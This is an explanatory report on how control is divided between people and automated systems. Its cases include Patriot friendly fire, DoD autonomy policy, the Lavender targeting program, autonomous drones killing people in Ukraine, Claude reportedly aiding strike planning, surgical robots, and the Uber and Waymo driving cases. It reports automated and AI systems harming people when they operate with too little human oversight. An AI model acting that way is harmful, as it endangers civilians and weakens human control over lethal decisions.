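Official explanations differed in how much they blamed the automation. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew fired "in perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also found that the identification equipment performed poorly and that nobody had combined Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors.

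The board's strongest point was that the automatic protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq's missiles came a few at a time. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots hit nine missiles. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, and every flight passed within range of a battery, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. The same classifier can be good enough in one setting and dangerous in another where real targets are rarer.

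Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled by the lack of a robust fix. The Army had also given crews the job of supervising the machine without making sure that they could judge when it was wrong. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) likewise treats the operators' training and the design of their role as part of the failure.

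The Army and Navy also chose how much to automate. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot and Aegis to examine how an organisation's policies and procedures affect people's reliance on a machine. Both systems can fire automatically, but the Navy has generally kept Aegis crews more closely involved than the Army kept Patriot crews in 2003.

### What the American rules require

The U.S. Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and the current version is *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023). The directive sorts weapons by what the operator decides, not by how advanced the technology is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the categories correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop.

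| Category | What the operator decides | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Which target, or which specific group of targets, to attack | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Whether to switch the weapon on, and whether to stop it | Phalanx in automatic mode | Not required for certain defensive uses against objects |
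| Autonomous, without supervision | Whether to switch the weapon on | A drone that searches an area and attacks what it recognises | Required for any lethal use |

In a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The exemption for supervised weapons covers the defence of bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It applies only to "materiel" targets, such as missiles and drones, so a supervised weapon meant to attack people would need the review.

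All these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it a flexible term that can vary by weapon, by type of warfare and even by function within a weapon. Human judgment covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not include control at the moment of firing.

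The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress must now be told. The Pentagon's description of its policy in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore misleading. An official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the Congressional Research Service reads the directive as including a category for weapons with the human out of the loop.

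The categories also rest partly on intention. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and attack targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous one is "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that policy alone makes some fielded weapons semi-autonomous, although they could act fully autonomously. Whether the operator of such a weapon is in or out of the loop may depend on a setting or an order, and outsiders can't easily check which applies. The Pentagon would not comment on any particular weapon when DefenseScoop asked about the review process for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

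### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, began using the phrase in 2013. It argued that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without really understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. The group later said that control requires predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, time to intervene, and someone who is accountable.

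The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments could endorse it without agreeing on its meaning. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, lists the variants. British doctrine refers both to "appropriate human oversight" and to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

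The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea precise in 2018. They proposed two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

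The Tornado case fails the tracking condition because the computer's classification did not respond to whether the aircraft was friendly, which was what mattered most to the people who deployed Patriot. The F/A-18 case is a problem for the tracing condition because the officer who readied the launchers apparently didn't understand that readying them would fire them.

Neither condition requires anyone to be present when the weapon fires. A ship's gun that reliably attacks only missiles could meet both if its commander understands its limits. A weapon could also fail both even if a hurried officer approves every strike. The two conditions fit the accidents better than a rule about who presses the button, but they are much harder to enforce. An inspector can check a weapon for a stop button, but there is no agreed test for whether it tracks moral reasons or how well its commander has to understand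 it.

### Targets proposed faster than people can check them

Some of the most consequential military AI analyses intelligence and proposes targets rather than firing weapons. A person approves the targets and so stays in the loop throughout, but the system can propose so many that the person has very little time for each.

The most detailed public account from Gaza appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that an internal check of a sample had found the program right about 90% of the time.

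The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must verify each target independently. Outsiders can't inspect the system, so how much analysts check remains in dispute. If the officers' figures are right, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At their figure of 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

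NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, and "helped to orchestrate" could describe many kinds of work. A mistaken American strike on a girls' school early in the war is better established. The United States had labelled the school as a military facility, and NOTUS attributes the mistake to data that were reportedly out of date. Whether an AI system proposed the school as a target is not established. Either way, someone who approves a target from the same outdated record is unlikely to notice the error.

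The US directive is of limited help here because it applies to weapon systems, and software that recommends targets on a headquarters screen is not clearly one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a single weapon system. The directive would then cover the software, but someone would still have to decide how many targets one person can properly review in an hour.

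### Drones that lose contact

In Ukraine, the push for autonomy comes mostly from jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and the enemy tries to cut the radio link before the drone reaches its target. One remedy is for the pilot to mark the target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it.

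Under the American definitions, the drone is still semi-autonomous after its link to the pilot fails, because a person selected the target and the drone only guides itself there. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. And if smoke hides the target and the software locks onto a similar vehicle nearby, the drone has in effect selected its own target. Losing the link has taken the pilot out of the loop, even though no one changed the drone's settings or decided to give it more authority.

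Drones that look for their own targets from the start are rarer. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026) describes a single test, as recounted by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. Quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked any target they found in a set area. Pilots flying other drones later saw the bodies of a "couple" of Russian soldiers. The test took place about two years before it became public in June 2026. The evidence is the maker's own account, and the claim that the quadcopters killed the soldiers is an inference from what the pilots later saw. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

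There is better evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Its operators had sent it to the station, and it was supposed to find a target by itself on the final stretch. Specialists who examined wreckage from such drones found no antennas for remote control, but they did find a small Nvidia computer holding images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. This drone's system had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching them. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were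 the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

The attack is hard to classify under the American definitions. Under them, an operator selects a target by picking a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not by picking a general class of object, such as a model of tank. The drone was autonomous if its operator picked only a general class, propane tanks. But the propane tanks at one named petrol station could count as a discrete group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

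The people who died were not the target, and neither label would have helped them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that international criminal law struggles with such cases because it depends on finding a person who intended a specific attack, and here the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He also describes the opposing view, that whoever launches a weapon is responsible for what it does, including for failing to take precautions. That view seems right here, since these operators chose to send an experimental weapon to a petrol station. It is less convincing where a commander had good reason to trust a weapon that then failed in a way nobody foresaw.

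### The dispute with Anthropic and the revision of the rules

Anthropic supplies AI to the US military, but its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two restrictions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged Hegseth's decision in court.

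The two sides were closer on weapons than their quarrel suggests. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates within the law. American policy allows fully autonomous weapons after a senior review, so "any lawful purpose" could include them. Amodei's objection would no longer apply once models became reliable enough, and the two sides did not agree on who should decide when that had happened.

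On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it could have issued one without publicity. By law, it must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

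Supporters and critics of the order agree that the technology is moving quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy may be outdated six months later, in which case even a yearly review would be too slow. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that haste will remove people from decisions to kill and so make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He also thinks Congress should write the central role of human judgment into law.

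The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would do some of this. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But it would put the directive's vaguest phrase into law without spelling out what the human judgment would consist of.

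The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo has since set deadlines for establishing it, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The Geneva conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In November 2026 its review conference in Geneva considered whether to start negotiating a binding agreement, but the legal news site Jurist reports that it did not open negotiations. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding.

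Løvold (2026), whose newsletter favours a treaty, describes how the text changed on the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, given that any one state could have blocked it.

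The United States prefers voluntary norms and doesn't support a ban on autonomous weapons. Its officials have said that the country may be compelled to build them if competitors do. The government also argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

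On the other side, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, but Jurist reports that this count also includes states that were only open to negotiating.

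The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome. It wants to ban weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to limit what the rest can target and where and for how long they can be used. Phalanx could stay in service under these rules, but Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters would be illegal even if they never hit a civilian.

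### Should only a human decide to kill?

ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) uses the moral claim in its title to defend the ban on weapons that attack people. Supporters of this claim usually argue that killing someone is justified, if at all, only when somebody has weighed the reasons for it and can answer for the decision. A machine that matches a person to a pattern has not weighed any reasons, so on this view its attack wrongs the victim even when a soldier would have fired at the same person. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate bill, similarly said that lethal decisions require "a conscience, not just an algorithm".

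The main objection is that the victims would probably care more about surviving than about the principle. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and if a machine made fewer such mistakes, more civilians would die under a ban. Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody has shown this advantage in a real war, and that weapons which spare soldiers may lead governments to fight more often. These are good replies, but they are about consequences. Better machines or better evidence could overturn them, while the moral claim doesn't depend on how well the machine performs.

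A harder problem for the moral claim is when the decision to kill takes place. An artillery crew that shells a hillside doesn't choose its victims individually either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of his quadcopters, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever launches such a weapon has decided that people in that area will die, and can be held to account for it, but hasn't judged whether a particular person there is a soldier, a medic or someone trying to surrender. An artillery crew doesn't make that judgment either, but it can be told not to fire where medics or civilians are likely to be. A ban on machines that choose human targets is easiest to defend where that judgment would differ from one person to the next, and hardest where everyone in the area is clearly a combatant.

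## How has robotics divided work between operators and robots?

Jamming cuts an attack drone off from its operator suddenly, but robotics has a longer history with connections that are only slow. Engineers handled the delay by having operators send goals instead of movement commands. The operator's role has kept changing since then, and in the newest systems it includes producing the data that make the operator less necessary.

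### Steering a machine through a delay

Around 1945, Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory developed mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. The operator stood outside a shielded room, watched through a window and moved one arm, while a linkage made a second arm inside copy it. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that motors and closed-circuit television soon replaced the linkages and the window, so the operator could be any distance away. In this kind of work, called teleoperation, the operator controls every movement and the machine makes no decisions.

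Remote control works well until distance delays the signal. Radio takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a movement at least 2.6 seconds after making it. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so an undersea vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound. Sound travels through seawater at 1,500 metres per second, so a signal takes two seconds to reach a vehicle 1.5 kilometres away and return.

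In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell put an artificial delay between the operator's arm and the robot's. Most operators spontaneously adopted a "move and wait" strategy. They made a short movement, stopped until they could see where the arm had ended up, and then moved again. This was slow but predictable, and Ferrell could calculate how long a task would take under delay from how people did it without one. If a task takes 20 seconds by direct control and needs 12 pauses to check, a three-second delay adds at least 36 seconds. With a 20-minute round trip, typical of Mars, the pauses would take four hours.

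Force feedback makes delayed control harder. A good remote arm pushes back on the operator's hand when it touches something, but if the push arrives seconds late, the hand is already making a different movement, which the push disturbs. Sheridan notes that this makes control unstable when force feedback is continuous.

One remedy for slow or delayed images was to keep the operator in direct control and improve the display. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed drawing the vehicle's predicted motion over the slow video or sonar image. In his simulations, operators could steer well in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. Other researchers drew a stick-figure arm over the delayed video of a real one. The stick figure moved immediately, so the operator could make several movements before stopping to check.

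The other remedy was supervisory control. In a routine like the one for taking a nut off a bolt, the computer at the far end does the fast work, so the operator waits once per goal instead of once per movement. Sheridan writes that he and William Ferrell showed in 1967 that this had advantages even without any delay, because a robot sometimes has to react faster than a distant person can, such as to avoid dropping something. This second reason has lasted longer than the first, because a better link would remove the delay but would not make the person react faster.

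Sheridan did not think anyone could settle in general what to control by hand and what to leave to the computer. He expected designers to decide this again in each new setting.

### One robot with four modes

Sheridan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguished between sharing control, where the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading it, where one hands the task to the other. Trading control back to the operator could make the group's robot arm jump, because the operator's master arm no longer matched its position after the computer had moved it. The system therefore had a separate state for removing the mismatch before the operator regained control.

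A wheeled robot from the Idaho National Laboratory shows how sharing and trading fit together. Bruemmer and colleagues (2005) describe it in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*. The operator could choose among four modes:

- In tele mode, the operator drives and the robot does nothing to prevent a collision.
- In safe mode, the operator still drives, but the robot stops before it hits something.
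- In shared mode, the robot finds its own way around obstacles. The operator can step in, and answers questions such as which way to go when the path is blocked.
- In autonomous mode, the operator sets a task, such as searching an area, and the robot does all the navigation.

Safe and shared modes are forms of shared control, because the person and the robot both influence the same movement. Being able to change modes during a job is called adjustable autonomy. When exploring a contaminated building, for example, the operator might use autonomous mode for a long empty corridor and shared mode for a cluttered storeroom. To push open a door that is ajar, the operator would have to switch back to tele mode, because the robot avoids touching obstacles in the other modes.

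As with the door, a safeguard that is right nearly everywhere can block the action a person needs, so somebody has to know when to switch it off. With this robot, that was always the operator's job. Some later robots ask for help when they are unsure.

### From fences to distances

By 1970, industrial robots were spot-welding and spray-painting on assembly lines, repeating movements that someone had programmed. The robots could not detect people, so manufacturers put them behind fences, and opening the gate stopped the machine. Because the fence separated workers from robots, nobody had to decide from moment to moment which of them should do what.

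Collaborative robots, or "cobots", work without a safety fence. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, does not use the term "collaborative robot". Under the revision, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics* (2025), only an application can qualify as collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings. This contradicts the name's suggestion that cobots are a safe type of robot. A light arm that passes a box of tissues to a worker might be harmless, but the same arm is dangerous when it carries a hot metal bolt.

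The revision also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative work. One of the specification's methods, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough from people that it can always stop before contact. The calculation adds up how far the worker and the robot can move before the robot stops. Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at one metre per second, and needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second, a usual assumption in such calculations, covers 0.8 metres in that half second. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and about 0.2 metres while braking. It must therefore begin reacting when the gap is 1.1 metres, plus a margin for sensor errors.

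A second method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps the force below the level that would cause injury. The limits depend on whether the robot could trap a hand against a surface or only knock it aside.

Roberta Nelson Shea chaired the working group on the standard and works for Universal Robots, which makes robots for this kind of use. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she writes that a finished "robot cell" must protect people but doesn't need a fence. Laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect them instead. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions of the robot itself, and the new one requires more than 20. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists other additions, including cybersecurity requirements and a division of robots into two classes, with a test of the maximum force for robots in the first.

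The United States has adopted the revision as R15.06-2025, according to the trade association A3. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the American version has a third part, which sets out what companies using robot cells must do to keep them safe after installation. The international standard did not cover these duties. They are important because a factory that gives a robot a sharper tool or a faster program has changed the application since it was validated.

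In most collaborative cells, the division of tasks is still fixed in advance, with the robot lifting the part and the worker fitting it. Only the robot's speed and its distance from the worker vary during the shift. The standard can regulate these because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people nearby are working adults. It does not apply to medical or household robots.

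### Who moves the scalpel

In July 2026, news organisations reported that humanoid robots had operated on pigs. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) called this a possible game changer for hospitals. Shi's *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (2026) explains that surgeons controlled the robot remotely, so despite its new shape, the work was divided the same way as in Goertz's system.

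Surgery has its own scale for describing that division. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that cars had defined levels of automation and medical robots did not, and proposed six:

- Level 0: the robot follows the surgeon's movements, even if it scales them down.
- Level 1: the surgeon has continuous control, and the robot guides or restricts the movement.
- Level 2: the surgeon starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches in a marked place, and the robot does it while the surgeon watches.
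- Level 3: the robot generates strategies, and the surgeon chooses or approves one.
- Level 4: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, much as a trainee does.
- Level 5: the robot performs an entire operation with no human needed.

From level 2 upward, supervisory control replaces teleoperation, so the surgeon gives instructions and intervenes instead of acting continuously.

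Surgeons' consoles such as the da Vinci, which turn hand movements into smaller movements of instruments inside the body, are at level 0 in this scheme. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* also places most commercial systems at level 0. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a survey of 49 robots cleared by the FDA between 2015 and 2023 that put 86% of them at level 1 and 6% at level 3. The surveys probably differ on how much help from the machine counts as assistance, but the surgeon moves the instrument under either classification.

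The exceptions mostly do narrow jobs. AquaBeam, at level 2, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a plan the surgeon has drawn. TSolution One, a level 3 device, cuts bone for joint replacements. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so a plan made in advance still fits. Such a plan is less likely to fit a gallbladder, which stretches, slides and looks different in every patient.

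Regulation may also keep surgical robots at low levels of autonomy. In the United States, they usually reach the market by a route that cost makers an average of $31 million, according to a 2010 survey that Yang and colleagues cite. The stricter route, which some future robots may have to take, cost $94 million. This difference gives makers a financial reason to leave every movement to the surgeon.

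### The gallbladder experiment

The strongest result so far with soft tissue comes from Johns Hopkins University and Stanford. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a da Vinci robot carried out one stage of gallbladder removal without a surgeon moving it. The robot had to place three clips on the bile duct and three on the artery, then cut the duct and the artery between their clips. This took 17 steps, counting every grasp, clip and cut.

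The system has two layers. Every three seconds, a planner processes recent camera images and produces an instruction in plain language, such as one to grab the gallbladder. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of motion. The planner also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, replaces the instruction with a correction, such as one to move the left gripper closer.

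People taught the robot both parts. The team recorded demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders from butchers, and the public version of the dataset, *ImitateCholec*, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations. Some went smoothly, but the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) explains that in others the demonstrator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then showed it how to recover. The lead engineer, Axel Krieger, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that this involved anticipating the robot's mistakes.

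The robot then worked on eight gallbladders it had not seen before and completed all 17 steps on each without a surgeon intervening. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the planner's accuracy as 97% for choosing the next step, 95% for detecting whether a correction was needed and 70% for choosing the right correction. In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran the robot slowly so that people could step in.

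A 100% success rate over eight gallbladders is limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed on three in ten would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time. People also loaded the clips and changed the tools, which a nurse would normally do. The organs had no blood flow and did not move with breathing.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, published in September 2026, reports that a robot using a different learning system completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits. The paper calls this shared autonomy because a surgeon chose each phase of the operation. The team had built a model to choose the phase, but it failed with the camera used in the live operations, so the surgeon did the job that SRT-H's planner had done in the laboratory. Training the robot on dead tissue beforehand did not change any of its decisions in the live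 animals, which is a reason for caution about moving from organs from a butcher to patients.

Krieger wants a surgeon to supervise throughout, watching the robot do parts of an operation and taking over if necessary. That would move the surgeon from being in the loop for every movement to being on the loop for most of them.

### Driving levels and who takes over

No field has written its roles down as explicitly as driving. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016 (2021). Levels 0 and 1 offer at most help with either steering or speed, and level 5 would drive anywhere a person could. The ones in between matter most here:

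| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Who takes over when the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and supervises | The driver, possibly without a warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving, under stated conditions | May stop watching, but must stay ready | The driver, when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving, under stated conditions | Nothing, and need not be in the car | The system, by bringing the car to a safe stop |

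The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, can include road type, weather, speed and time of day. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first level 3 system certified for German motorways, originally worked only in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. The driver could read a message while the system was driving, but had to take over when the traffic cleared. The United Nations regulation for such systems gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts its own emergency manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in that time.

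A level therefore describes how responsibility is divided between the driver and a feature, not how well the feature drives. A level 2 system could drive thousands of kilometres without help and still be level 2, because the driver remains responsible for noticing its mistakes. At level 3, the driver can stop paying attention but must return to full attention when the system requests it, which people find harder than either driving or being driven.

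The scheme works in theory because someone is always responsible for the driving, but it depends on that person being able to do what the level assigns to them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was in control, and a single operator sat at the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

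1. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 mph, the car was some 110 metres away, ample distance to stop.
2. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the class, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
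3. At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. It then held back any braking for one second, a feature that Uber had added because false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing.
4. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, and relied on the operator for that.
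5. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and braked after it.

For much of the trip, the operator had been looking down at a television programme on a phone. The board named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. That braking system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulated variations.

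The operator failed, but the design made the consequences much worse. Uber made the operator responsible for handling emergencies, yet its system gave no warning until it was too late for anyone to react. An attentive operator could have seen Herzberg and braked without an alert. But the system had no protection against inattention, which is usual among people who supervise a machine that rarely fails.

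### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo runs level 4 taxis without anyone at the wheel, so the car has to handle whatever the operator in Tempe was there for. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's staff watch remotely but don't drive the cars, although critics sometimes assume they do. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual arrangement of cones at roadworks, it can send a question to a member of staff, who sees its camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes, and can reject the suggestion.

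Engineers arrived at the same solution for the Moon. The vehicle makes the fast decisions, and the distant person supplies information that can arrive a few seconds late. Remote staff are in the loop only while a car is waiting for an answer. They cannot prevent a collision that develops in two seconds, so the design does not rely on them to do so.

However good the operators' answers are, a small staff can serve a large fleet only as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation first. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in the road.

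Freeways were a harder test for Waymo's driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, according to the company, there were no collisions or injuries. It also reports that Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

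According to the same article, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers a lot of driving, and the difference is too large to dismiss. It doesn't contradict California's decision, because an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car behaves when a police officer has suspended the normal rules of a freeway.

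A role that people can change between trips is much easier to correct than one that has to change during an emergency. California removed one type of road from the cars' operational design domain and left them in service on the rest, without having to put a driver back in every car. In Tempe, no such change was possible 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Corrections that become training data

In all these cases, the operator did a job that engineers had defined. Operators of robots that learn from people have a second job, because their actions can also train the next version of the robot.

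Corrections matter so much because a robot that has seen only good demonstrations will sooner or later drift a little off course. It is then in a position no demonstrator was in, so it makes a larger mistake and drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) formalizes this problem. If a robot makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, its expected total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². If a person instead shows it what to do in the situations it gets into, the error grows roughly in proportion to εT, provided that mistakes are recoverable. With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, the two expressions come to 10 and 0.1. These are worst-case bounds, but they explain why the SRT-H team staged failures. The team also used a version of this method to refine the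 planner, and The Robot Report describes the robot learning from spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left".

In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a robot practised tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's circuit board, while a person watched and took over with a handheld controller when the robot went wrong. The robot learned from these interventions and from its own successes and failures. People intervened often at first, then less as training went on. After one to two and a half hours of training per task, the robot succeeded almost every time, about twice as often on average as robots trained by imitation.

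The same approach now works with general-purpose models, which learn many tasks from images, language and recorded movements before being trained for a particular job. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes one such model. It first learned from demonstrations, then practised on its own while people corrected it, and was finally trained to favour the actions that had led to success. This more than doubled how many tasks it completed per hour on some of the hardest ones, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

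In these systems the operator's role shrinks by design, and engineers treat a falling number of interventions as a measure of progress. The measure is imperfect because the number also falls if the operator gets bored or learns to tolerate small mistakes. To tell whether the robot has improved, someone has to check the results separately from the interventions.

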